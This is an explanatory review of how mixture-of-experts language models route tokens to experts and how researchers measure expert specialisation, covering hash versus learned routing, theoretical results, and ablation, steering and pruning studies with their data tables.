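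With 64 experts in a single layer and a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens, each expert handles about 125 tokens. The table shows perplexity on Reddit discussions for this setting.

| How the layer chooses an expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One ordinary block for every token | 24.90 |
| Learned gate (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Table balanced by token frequency | 23.16 |
| K-means clusters of similar tokens | 23.90 |
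| Same clusters, each spread over all experts | 23.17 |
| Table based on the previous token | 24.16 |
| Table based on position in the text | 25.07 |

Roller and colleagues found that assigning tokens to experts with a random table worked better than using a learned gate. Grouping similar tokens together did worse than grouping tokens at random, and spreading similar tokens across experts recovered the lost performance. The researchers suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, so it may help to give them to different experts. If so, an expert can be useful even when its tokens have nothing recognisable in common.

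In Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, experts trained on random documents did worse than a single model. The difference from random token grouping is probably that an expert assigned 125 random tokens sees the same small set repeatedly, while a random set of documents looks like any other. Position in the text also carries almost no information about the input, and routing by position gave no improvement over the ordinary block.

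Hash routing matched the gate at 16 experts and did better as the number of experts grew. But with 16 experts in each of five layers, the gate did better, scoring 23.00 against 23.21 (lower is better). The gate also did better on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,739 tokens, scoring 31.76 against 32.32. Many tokens in such a large vocabulary are rare, and a fixed table cannot group them sensibly.

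The comparison also depended on tuning. The gate's perplexity was 24.80 without a load-balancing penalty and 23.65 with a good one, a difference larger than the gap by which it trailed hashing. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also concludes that the training recipe matters more to routing quality than the mechanism does. Roller and colleagues took their results as a sign that none of the learned routers of the time worked particularly well.

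Ternovtsii and Bilak ran a later test with the small models described above, where a token could use a dozen experts.

| Router | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned linear gate | 32.76 |
| Learned centres, cosine similarity (best version) | 33.93 |
| No experts, same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Centres frozen at random | 35.03 |
| Fixed table based on position | 36.04 |

They emphasise that fixed routing lost little, with perplexity only 1.1 to 2.1 points worse than with the best cosine router. But both fixed-routing models did worse than the model without experts, so their extra parameters brought no benefit for the same computation. Each fixed-routing model was trained only once, although the gaps are several times larger than the variation between runs of the cosine router. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the fixed routing that succeeded in 2021 used a table over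 token identities and neither of these fixed routers did.

DeepSeek's use of hash routing in the first layers of V4 is the clearest sign that it works at scale. Those layers were dense in the previous model, V3, so the change does not show that hashing beats a learned gate there. Hashing does make sense in early layers, because the hidden state contains little context and a gate would have little to use besides the token's identity. Roller and colleagues found that hashing worked best in later layers, but even in the worst position it matched a gate in a good one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes all of the newer model's feed-forward layers as standard DeepSeekMoE, the company's usual expert design. That may mean a return to learned gates throughout, but DeepSeek also uses that name for V4's layers.

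Fixed assignments can produce a working model. The evidence that a learned gate is better comes mostly from small models, where its advantage is a few per cent in perplexity and depends on the setting.

### When a gate provably finds hidden clusters

In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved that a gate trained only on the prediction error can discover groups in its inputs, for a particular kind of artificial data. Each input belongs to one of *K* equally common clusters and consists of several patches, each a vector of *d* numbers. The task is to predict whether the input's label is +1 or −1.

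| Patch | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | the cluster's own label direction, multiplied by the label |
| Marker | a direction that identifies the cluster |
| Distractor | another cluster's label direction, with a random sign |
| All others | random noise |

A network has to know which cluster an input belongs to in order to read its label, because the distractor looks exactly like a label from another cluster. A network that processes each patch separately and adds up the results cannot use the cluster marker to tell the label from the distractor. If distractors are as strong as labels, any such network gets at least one input in eight wrong, and averaging many such networks does not help.

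A mixture of these networks can perform almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues assume that the label and marker directions are all at right angles, that there are somewhat more experts than clusters, and that the number of training examples grows at least in proportion to *d*. Each expert cubes its internal values, the router runs one expert per input with some added noise, and training rescales each expert's gradient so that those receiving more inputs do not learn faster. Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, the experts divide into *K* groups, each accurate on one cluster, and the router sends nearly every input to a suitable expert.

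In the proof, the division begins with the experts' random initial weights, which determine which expert ends up with which cluster. The router's weights all start at zero, so at first the noise spreads inputs almost evenly. Each expert's initial weights are slightly closer to one cluster's label direction than to the others, and the cubing amplifies this lead. Once the experts differ, the prediction error depends on which expert handles an input, and the router learns the markers from it.

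Experiments with four clusters and eight experts matched the theory, and showed that a model's accuracy may not reflect how well it recovers the clusters. Chen and colleagues measured how mixed each expert's inputs were. A score of 0 means that every expert received inputs from only one cluster, and a score of about 1.39 means that every expert received an even mixture of all four.

| Model | Accuracy | Mixing |
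|---|---|---|
| Single nonlinear network | 79.5% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 93.0% | 1.30 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.5% | 0.10 |

The mixture of linear experts reached 93% even though its router had hardly separated the clusters, so a gain from adding experts does not show that they have specialised. In one run of the nonlinear version, four experts took one cluster each and the other four received nothing. A load-balancing measure would have prevented this, but it would still have allowed two experts to share each cluster.

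On real images, the benefit of adding experts depended on whether the task had a cluster structure. Adding experts to the image classifier ResNet18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, from 95.5% to 95.3%. When the task was to tell whether a picture had been rotated by 30 degrees, experts raised accuracy from 88.2% to 92.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the kinds of object in the pictures act as hidden clusters in the rotation task.

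Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extended the theory to predicting a continuous number. Their inputs scatter around one mean per cluster. The correct output is a function specific to the cluster plus a multiple of a function that all clusters share. The shared function's coefficients are positive in some clusters and negative in others, and they sum to zero. When a single network is trained on all the clusters, the signals about the shared function therefore cancel out. In the cases covered by the paper's analysis, none of the network's neurons ever aligns with the shared function's direction better than chance.

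A mixture can learn both functions because the router separates the clusters, so the signals no longer cancel. Kawata and colleagues prove that, after the router is trained, its row for each cluster's best-scoring expert points towards that cluster's mean, while its rows for experts that specialise in other clusters point away from it. This holds even though the noise in each input is much larger than the mean. In this setting, the prediction error does lead the router to the cluster centres.

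Kawata and colleagues analyse a training procedure quite unlike that of a language model. It first trains only the experts, until they begin to differ, and then only the router, in a single step. The experts then restart from random weights and learn from the inputs the router sends them, with each input going to every expert that has a non-negative score for it. Finally, the experts' output weights are fitted separately. The analysis also assumes a fixed number of equally common clusters, functions of equal difficulty whose directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, and cluster means at right angles to those directions.

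In both theorems, a marker patch or a shifted mean in the input identifies its cluster, so a clustering algorithm might find the same groups. Both proofs compare the mixture with a single network, so they do not show that a gate is better than clustering. The theorems also assume that each input belongs to exactly one cluster. A token in a language model can be a Spanish word, a verb and part of a contract at once, and its hidden state changes as the model learns. Given these differences and the added requirement of an even load across experts, the theorems cannot be used to predict which of these groupings a router will follow.

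## What it means for an expert to specialise, and how it is measured

Researchers therefore have to measure which groupings a trained router follows. Their findings often seem to conflict, partly because "specialise" can describe five different relationships between an expert and a domain.

1. *Preference.* The expert receives more of the domain's tokens than chance would give it.
2. *Purity.* It receives little else.
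3. *Coverage.* It handles most of the domain's tokens.
4. *Functional specialisation.* Removing it hurts the model on that domain more than on others.
5. *Usability in isolation.* A subset of experts can serve the domain without the rest.

The first three need only counts. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 tokens, 10,000 of them code, and expert A receives 1,000 tokens, 300 of them code. Its purity is 300/1,000 = 30%, and its coverage is 300/10,000 = 3%. Its preference is its purity divided by code's share of the corpus, 30%/10% = 3. In general, for expert *E* and domain *u*,

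$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(u \mid E)}{p(u)}$$

where *p*(*u* | *E*) is the domain's share of the expert's tokens and *p*(*u*) is its share of all tokens. The table adds two more experts for comparison.

| Expert | Tokens received | Of which code | Preference | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 3 | 30% | 3% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 1% |
| C | 40,000 | 8,000 | 2 | 20% | 80% |

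Someone could call any of these the code expert, even though most of A's tokens are not code, B handles only 1% of the code, and C is a generalist that also handles most of the code.

Coverage equals preference times the expert's share of all tokens, here 3 × 1% = 3%. If load balancing holds every expert to 1% of the tokens, none can cover more than 10% of the code, however well the router separates tokens by domain. Baseline coverage is higher in layers that run several experts per token. In gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per token, an expert with no domain preference covers 12.5% of every domain.

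Counts cannot establish the last two claims because, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*, a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. They therefore measure an expert's contribution to a token as its routing weight times the length of its output vector. Evidence for one claim is also weak evidence for the others. *RouterInterp* notes that reports of experts for particular languages or tasks show that an expert takes part in handling that language or task, but not that it does nothing else.

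### Domains, micro-domains and token categories

All these measures depend on how the researcher divides the text. A domain is a broad subject or kind of text, such as medicine or program code. A micro-domain is a finer category. It may lie inside one domain, as drug names do, or appear in several, as closing brackets do. A token-level category is a micro-domain recognisable from the token alone, such as digits, the word "the" or closing brackets. Closing brackets in LaTeX, the markup language for typesetting formulas, are not a token-level category, because recognising them requires context.

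Herbst and colleagues found an expert in the last layer of OLMoE that appears to do exactly that job: it closes brackets in LaTeX. To measure how unusual each expert is, they sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. They then compared the expert's distribution over the clusters, *P*, with the average for its layer, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

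$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no clusters. Expert A, with 30% code against an average of 10%, would score only 0.047 if the two categories were "code" and "other".

They calculated the score once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens its output makes more likely. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored 0.065 on its input and 0.349 on its output. With ten clusters, both scores were below 0.05. The expert therefore looks highly selective only when it is measured by its output and the clusters are fine enough. The input score is also limited because the clusters ignore context, so the letter C in a formula counts the same as the letter C in a sentence.

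An expert that seems to specialise in mathematics may be responding to LaTeX markup instead. Testing it on mathematics written out in plain words and on LaTeX in a history paper would help to decide. If it contributes only to the second, it follows markup rather than subject. Counting its use by corpus would not separate the two, because scientific papers contain both mathematics and LaTeX. An expert's apparent specialism can also depend on whether it is judged by its input or its output. One OLMoE expert mostly receives connecting words such as "and" and "into", which suggests that it handles grammar, but it promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell", which suggests that it handles a subject.

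### How averages create and hide differences

The simplest way to measure specialisation is to apply the preference formula to a corpus with labelled parts. *RouterInterp* does this with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection that includes scientific papers, court opinions and program code. Averages of this kind can make experts look more or less specialised than they are.

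Suppose closing brackets make up 6% of code tokens and 1% of all others. In the corpus of 100,000 tokens, that is 600 brackets in code and 900 elsewhere. An expert that takes every bracket and nothing else has a purity of 40% for code and a preference of 4, higher than expert A's. Yet it treats a bracket in code exactly like a bracket in a novel, and its preference for code arises only because brackets are more common there.

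Suppose an expert receives the closing brackets in code, the drug names in medical text and the case citations in law, and each category makes up 1% of its domain. The expert receives 1% of the tokens in each domain, so its preference for each domain is 1. An expert that received tokens at random would have the same preferences.

Comparing identical tokens across domains removes the first problem. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, repeated their analysis on only the tokens that occurred in all 18 of their text samples. This left 6 to 11 distinct tokens, depending on the model, which filled 9% to 16% of the positions. Any remaining difference between domains must come from context. Finer categories address the second problem, but they divide the data more thinly. An expert that received 300 tokens can have received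 tokens from at most 300 of 5,000 clusters, so it would look specialised even if the router had chosen at random. Herbst and colleagues therefore simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average distribution, and subtract its score from the real expert's.

The measured routing can also depend on the token's position. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, recorded the routing at the last token of each question and averaged it by domain. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", whatever the subject. If they do, the test compares the same token across domains, and similar routing may show only that this token always goes to the same experts. A sound test needs samples with different endings, or routing from the whole passage.

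### Overlap and concentration

Wang and colleagues compare domains by their sets of top experts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of experts in both, divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of eight experts that share six have a similarity of 6/10 = 0.6. Two sets of eight drawn at random from 64 experts share one on average, for a similarity of about 0.07.

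This measure can mislead even when it is computed over the whole passage. Suppose a layer runs one expert per token, and 70% of the tokens in both medical and legal text are common words, which experts 1 and 2 divide equally. The remaining 30% go to expert 3 in medical text and expert 4 in legal text. The top two experts are the same in both domains, so the similarity is 1, even though 30% of the tokens go to different experts. Comparing the top three experts instead gives a similarity of 0.5.

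Overlap also needs an upper reference point, because two samples from the same domain rarely produce identical sets. Zhou and colleagues split each domain's documents in half and compared the halves with each other and with other domains. They worked with neurons, the values that an expert computes between its input and output matrices, and picked the 6.25% that contributed most in each layer. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 6.25%.

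That baseline is too easy to beat if a few busy experts hold most of the selected neurons. Zhou and colleagues therefore also drew neurons at random while keeping the number selected in each expert fixed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this raised the expected overlap between halves of the same domain to 37.7%, against an actual overlap of 66.1%. When they divided each neuron's score by the square root of the number of tokens its expert had processed, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap shrank from about 50 to 28 percentage points, so much of the original gap reflected how often each domain used each expert.

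Task format can also be mistaken for domain. Across the six models studied, neuron sets from multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks on the same subject overlapped by 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Comparing multiple-choice law questions with free-text coding tasks would therefore mix the effects of subject and format.

Wang and colleagues also compute the Gini coefficient, which Yang used for expert load, from routing weights. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the average weight of expert *i* in a layer of *N* experts,

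$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2N \sum_i c_i}$$

For four experts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the Gini coefficient is 3.6/8 = 0.45. Its calculation doesn't use domains, so it cannot show specialisation by itself. The coefficient is 0 if each of four experts serves a different one of four equally large domains, and also if each takes a quarter of every domain.

The top-k rule alone can also produce high values. If a layer always gave equal weight to the same *k* of its *N* experts, the coefficient would be 1 − *k*/*N*. That is 0.875 for OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts, and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. Wang and colleagues report averages of 0.896 for OLMoE and 0.947 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. They attribute the higher value to the larger pool of experts, which they say amplifies the dominance of a few, but it may reflect little more than the lower ratio of *k*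 to *N*.

### Labels written by a language model

Counts show where tokens go, but someone still has to describe what the tokens sent to an expert have in common. Herbst and colleagues automate this step with a language model. They give the model 20 short passages in which an expert contributed strongly, along with the words the expert promoted, and ask for a one-sentence label. They then give it the label and 20 other passages, ten from the same expert and ten from other experts in its layer, and ask which ones fit.

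The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that belong to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's passages that the judge accepts):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

What counts as a good score depends on the share of test passages that belong to the expert. A judge that accepts every passage scores 0.67 when half of them belong to the expert, but only 0.26 in the *RouterInterp* test, where 15 of 100 do. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable.

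Testing labels on held-out passages exposes some false ones. A Qwen3 expert received a label about "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions" because a few striking examples mentioned Socrates and Murphy's law. The label scored only 0.30, and a closer look showed that the expert responds to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic. However, a label can predict an expert's passages well and still name the wrong category. One OLMoE expert's label, about names and places from non-Western cultures, scored 0.88, but Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter patterns such as "iy" and "uru". These patterns are common in such names, but "uru" also occurs in "GuruFocus", a website that appears among the expert's examples.

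The choice of passages introduces another bias. Herbst and colleagues draw them from the 40 where the expert contributed most, which leaves out its weaker and possibly more varied contributions. *RouterInterp* instead scores labels on any passage containing a token that the router sent to the expert.

A stricter test of an expert's label is to write new sentences from the label alone. Herbst and colleagues did this for 30 OLMoE experts. In each sentence, they marked a word that should activate the expert and a word the expert should promote. Sentences written for other experts served as the control, and in 80% of those cases the expert did not run. This supports the labels, but measuring what an expert contributes does not show how the model would perform without it.

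### Removing experts

Researchers can answer that question directly by ablation, which means disabling an expert and measuring the model's errors again. Suppose that disabling expert A raises the prediction loss by 0.05 on code and 0.01 on other text. The loss rises five times as much on code, which fits the definition of functional specialisation. But suppose also that the expert processed 3% of the code tokens and only 0.78% of the others. If the damage is confined to those tokens, their loss rises by an average of about 1.7 per code token and 1.3 per other token. Most of the fivefold difference then reflects routing preference, and only a small part reflects a computation that matters more for code.

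Ablation can also exaggerate an expert's importance. Without the expert, its tokens go to others that have not adapted to them, and removing any expert that receives many tokens harms a great deal of text. The effect should therefore be compared with the effect of removing a random expert and with that of removing one that receives as many tokens. Wang and colleagues list the lack of such a comparison among the limitations of their ablation. Ablation can also understate an expert's importance, because if two experts do the same work, removing either one may change very little.

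Zhou and colleagues found that removing the 10% of neurons that contributed most on code brought scores on two programming tests to almost zero in all six models. As a control, they removed a random 10%, which never lowered the score on any test by more than 16 points. However, they tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain, so the experiment shows that the models need these neurons for code, but not that they need them more for code than for law.

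The test used to measure specialisation can be misleading. Removing an older Qwen model's main neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised its accuracy on a set of medical research questions from 14.6% to 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%. The removal changed which answer the model favoured but did not improve its medical knowledge.

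To test whether experts are usable in isolation, a researcher does the reverse, keeping a chosen subset of experts and removing the rest. The controls are a random subset of the same size and a subset chosen for a different domain. *RouterInterp* cites work in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after losing half its experts. Without the second control, researchers can't tell from such a result whether the remaining half would have worked just as well for law or medicine.

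## Evidence that experts specialise by domain

Some evidence that experts specialise by domain comes from counting how often each expert runs on different kinds of text. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that remove the experts one domain uses most, give them more weight, or delete all the others.

### How expert use varies with the text

*OLMoE* (2024) reports such counts for an open model that runs 8 of 64 experts per token. An expert that didn't specialise would process 12.5% of the tokens in every domain, but many experts processed a much larger or smaller share of the tokens from specialised sources such as scientific papers. Mixtral's experts showed little specialisation, probably because its developers made them by copying parts of a dense model, as Wang and colleagues note.

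*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with the auxiliary loss and the other with bias balancing. It gives each expert's load on Wikipedia articles, code and maths problems as a multiple of an even share. If an expert receives an even share of all text, this multiple equals its routing preference. The loads differed more between domains in the model with bias balancing. Wang and colleagues mention a similar comparison in the report on dots.llm1, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu.

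All these counts support specialisation in the sense of preference, and OLMoE's figures also measure coverage.

DeepSeek's researchers also cited the effect of removing experts as evidence of specialisation. As Wang and colleagues summarise the argument, a model with more specialised experts should lose more performance when its top experts are removed, because the others cannot replace them. This is a reasonable test of redundancy, but it does not favour specialisation by domain over any other kind, since a model would also perform worse after losing an irreplaceable expert for closing brackets.

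### Removing one domain's experts

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested removing experts separately for each domain. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer, and ranked the experts by the total routing weight they received on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems.

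The top 16 experts per layer were largely different in each domain. This is weak evidence of specialisation on its own, because two random sets of 16 would share only one expert on average. But the rankings were also stable within a domain. The top 128 experts for four mathematics competitions overlapped by more than 84%, compared with 50% for random sets of that size. For programming, five example problems were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128.

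The team then removed the experts that were in the top 128 for only one domain. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing the experts specific to one domain lowered the model's score in that domain by 7.6 to 11.8 points and changed its other scores by at most 2.3 points, sometimes raising them. This is the clearest evidence for functional specialisation by domain in a large model. The specialisation is limited, however, since the model kept 87% of its mathematics score without the mathematics-only experts.

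The removed experts were by definition used more in one domain than in the others, so most of the damage was bound to fall in that domain. A control for this would be to remove other experts that are used as much on mathematics as these, and just as much on science and code. Dong and colleagues' main experiments don't include this control.

### Giving a domain's experts more weight

If an expert is good at mathematics, giving it more weight might improve the model's answers to mathematics questions. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) tried this with a three-step method on ten models with 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters, including OLMoE, several Qwen3 models and both gpt-oss models.

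1. *Find the important tokens.* For each token in a set of questions, they multiply the token's input vector, entry by entry, by the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. The length of the result estimates how much the token matters. The top 15% to 50% of tokens count as "domain-specific" and the rest as "common".
2. *Score the experts.* An expert's score is the share of the domain's tokens it processes, multiplied by the difference between the domain-specific and common shares of those tokens:

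$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

3. *Steer.* They multiply the router's weights for the best-scoring experts by a constant, such as 3.

An expert that runs on 20% of the tokens, of which 60% are domain-specific and 40% common, scores 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. An expert that runs on every token gets a negative score, because most tokens are common. The score screens out experts that mainly handle ordinary words. But it uses text from only one domain, so an expert that processes informative words in any subject would score well on mathematics, biology and law.

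In the first test, Do and colleagues strengthened only the top-scoring expert and used a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%. Do and colleagues conclude that every model has at least one domain-specific expert for mathematics.

They then steered about 1% of the experts in four models, separately for each subject. They compared the results with RICE, a method that strengthens experts associated with reasoning rather than with a subject, and with supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples with answers) of small added modules equal to 2.7% of the model's parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry in MMLU-Pro, and over the last three in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

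| Test | Model | Original | RICE | Fine-tuning | Domain steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 69.6 |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 63.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 67.1 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 69.8 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 64.4 | 54.5 | 59.8 | 69.5 |
| | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 51.9 | 36.4 | 34.2 | 56.7 |
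| | gpt-oss-20b | 52.5 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 65.6 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 |

Domain steering had the best average in every row. Do and colleagues chose the experts using only MMLU-Pro questions, so the gains on GPQA show that the same experts also help on other questions on the same subjects.

It is less clear that the gains come from subject knowledge. The largest improvement on MMLU-Pro was in chemistry with gpt-oss-120b, from 50.2 to 79.2. RICE, which does not target chemistry, reached 78.0, and fine-tuning reached 79.8. The original score was probably low for some reason other than missing chemistry experts. Fine-tuning was also a weak baseline in three of the eight rows, where it left the model worse than before.

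The method is also sensitive to its settings. With gpt-oss-20b on biology, steering 20 experts raised accuracy from 76.4 to 78.7, but steering 5, 10 or 50 lowered it to about 74. Do and colleagues compared these settings on the same exam they used for the headline result, so the reported gain may be larger than a new test would show. Weakening the same 20 experts to a tenth of their weight gave 77.0, also slightly above the original model. If both strengthening and weakening a set of experts help a little, a small gain is poor evidence that those experts hold the subject's knowledge.

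The main experiments do not steer random experts, or experts that are used equally often, for comparison. They also do not test whether strengthening the chemistry experts helps in other domains, such as law. The results show that a few experts can influence a model's answers substantially, but they do not establish functional specialisation.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguish two properties of experts that steering studies can confuse. They call an expert a "domain expert" if a domain's tokens activate it often and with high certainty, and a "driver expert" if it has a strong causal effect. They measure that effect by slightly disturbing the router scores and recording how much the model's predictions change.

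Experiments with Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE covered three tasks: emotions in television dialogue, school mathematics and the MMLU exam. Most active experts were generalists in all three. Multiplying the scores of domain experts by a factor such as 1.2 raised accuracy by an average of 2.08 points, and doing the same for driver experts raised it by 3.00. Lowering the scores usually hurt accuracy more than raising them helped. On the dialogue task, Mixtral's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.6% with higher domain-expert scores and fell to 44.1% with lower ones.

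These results show that the chosen experts matter, but they are weaker evidence that those experts specialise by domain. The certainty score is calculated separately for each domain, so an expert that ran with full weight on every token of every domain would get the top score in all of them. Some of the domains are also very broad. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the typical tokens of its domain experts include "hypertension", "treaty" and "revolution". In mathematics, strengthening domain experts and strengthening driver experts gave identical scores in all three models, so the two groups may have been largely the same. The tables include no randomly chosen experts for comparison.

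Multiplying a router score by a number above 1 is an awkward way to strengthen an expert because it lowers negative scores. In the toy layer from the section on gated routing, expert 4 has a score of −1.0, and multiplying it by 1.2 gives −1.2, which makes the expert less likely to run. Adding a fixed positive amount avoids this problem.

### Experts for languages

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four models route the same passages in English and 12 other languages. In the early and late layers, the other languages used very different experts from English. The difference was smaller in the middle layers, especially for languages the models understood well.

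One study identified specialised experts by subtracting each expert's activation rate on general English text from its rate on another language, mathematics or medicine. With a threshold of 0.3 for this difference (for example, 45% of tokens against 15%), no expert in any of the four models specialised in both a non-English language and either mathematics or medicine. Few experts specialised in a language or a subject at all, so some of this separation could be chance.

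They then strengthened the middle-layer mathematics experts, which they had identified from English text, while the models solved problems in ten other languages. Average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b, from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE. Random changes to the routing generally lowered scores. In English, however, the same steering slightly reduced mathematics accuracy in all three models. This is probably because the routers already used these experts well in English but underused them in the other languages.

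Blocking language experts has much larger effects. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use across the languages they compared. They blocked these experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages. The table shows the model's accuracy and how consistently it answered in the language of the question.

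| Language | Accuracy, intact | Early experts blocked | Late experts blocked | Consistency, intact | Late experts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Blocking Swahili's experts in the early layers lowered Swahili's score by 48 points and the other seven languages' scores by 1.6 points on average, which is strong evidence of functional specialisation. Blocking French experts in the late layers did not impair the model's mathematics but made it answer in the wrong language, so those experts appear to control the language of the output. Blocking language experts in the middle layers only lowered average accuracy from 84.5 to 83.6.

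English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, yet blocking the English ones in early layers lowered the English score by less than a point. An expert can run mostly on English and still be easy to replace, perhaps because many others can do the same work.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports how many experts favour Hebrew or English in two other models. Of 128 experts in a Nemotron model, 18 favoured Hebrew, 16 favoured English and 94 were shared. In a Qwen model the figures were 28, 44 and 56. However, the study averages each expert's score over all layers, and expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in another. The counts are therefore weak evidence about individual experts.

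### Keeping only a domain's experts

Pruning deletes experts permanently, which tests whether a subset works on its own. Dong and colleagues used it on DeepSeek-R1 too, keeping half the experts in each layer. Their own method scores an expert by its routing weight and the length of its output vector, and gives more importance to tokens whose hidden state the layer changes most. The averages below cover eight tests in mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer.

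| Experts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 67.2 |
| Best half, chosen separately for each domain | 66.6 |
| Best half, one choice for all domains | 61.5 |
| Half that ran most often in each domain | 31.6 |
| Random half | 17.4 |

A single half chosen for all six domains kept 91% of the full model's score. A separate half for each domain performed almost as well as the full model, but choosing by domain raised the average by only about five points over the single half, and half of that gain came from the finance test. Most of what a domain's half contributes is therefore useful in other domains too.

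Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, tested whether the experts that most favour code are the ones a programming model needs. Jha pruned two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and measured the share of Python problems they solved on the first attempt. One method chose experts by the ratio of their contribution to code to their contribution to general text. An expert's contribution is its routing weight times its output length, averaged over all tokens. This ratio closely resembles routing preference.

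| How the half to keep was chosen | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| Average contribution per token processed | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Total routing weight | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Ratio of code to general contribution | 20.1 | 64.0 |
| Random | 31.1 | 9.1 |

In Qwen3.6, keeping the half of the experts with the highest ratio of code contribution to general-text contribution worked worse than keeping a random half. For example, an expert that contributes 0.02 to code and 0.001 to general text would have a ratio of 20, while one that contributes 1 to both would have a ratio of 1. The method would keep the first and delete the second, even though code depends on the second far more. In Gemma 4, the ratio worked much better than random selection but still far worse than total routing weight. Gemma 4 also has a full-sized feed-forward block that runs on every token alongside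 the experts, which may have protected some of the shared computation.

The successful pruning hurt general ability more than coding. In Qwen3.6, perplexity rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general conversation. This supports functional specialisation, but the pruned model also lost 4.5 points on a second, broader set of programming problems, and perplexity was unreliable in Jha's experiments. The random half of Qwen3.6 had a better perplexity on code than the full model but solved only about a third as many problems.

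Jha kept only a quarter of a model's experts and concluded that the resulting failures came from a general loss of capacity rather than from the loss of specialists. The full model sent 49% to 60% of its routing weight to experts that the pruning would delete. This share was only one percentage point higher for problems the pruned model failed than for problems it solved, a difference within the range of chance.

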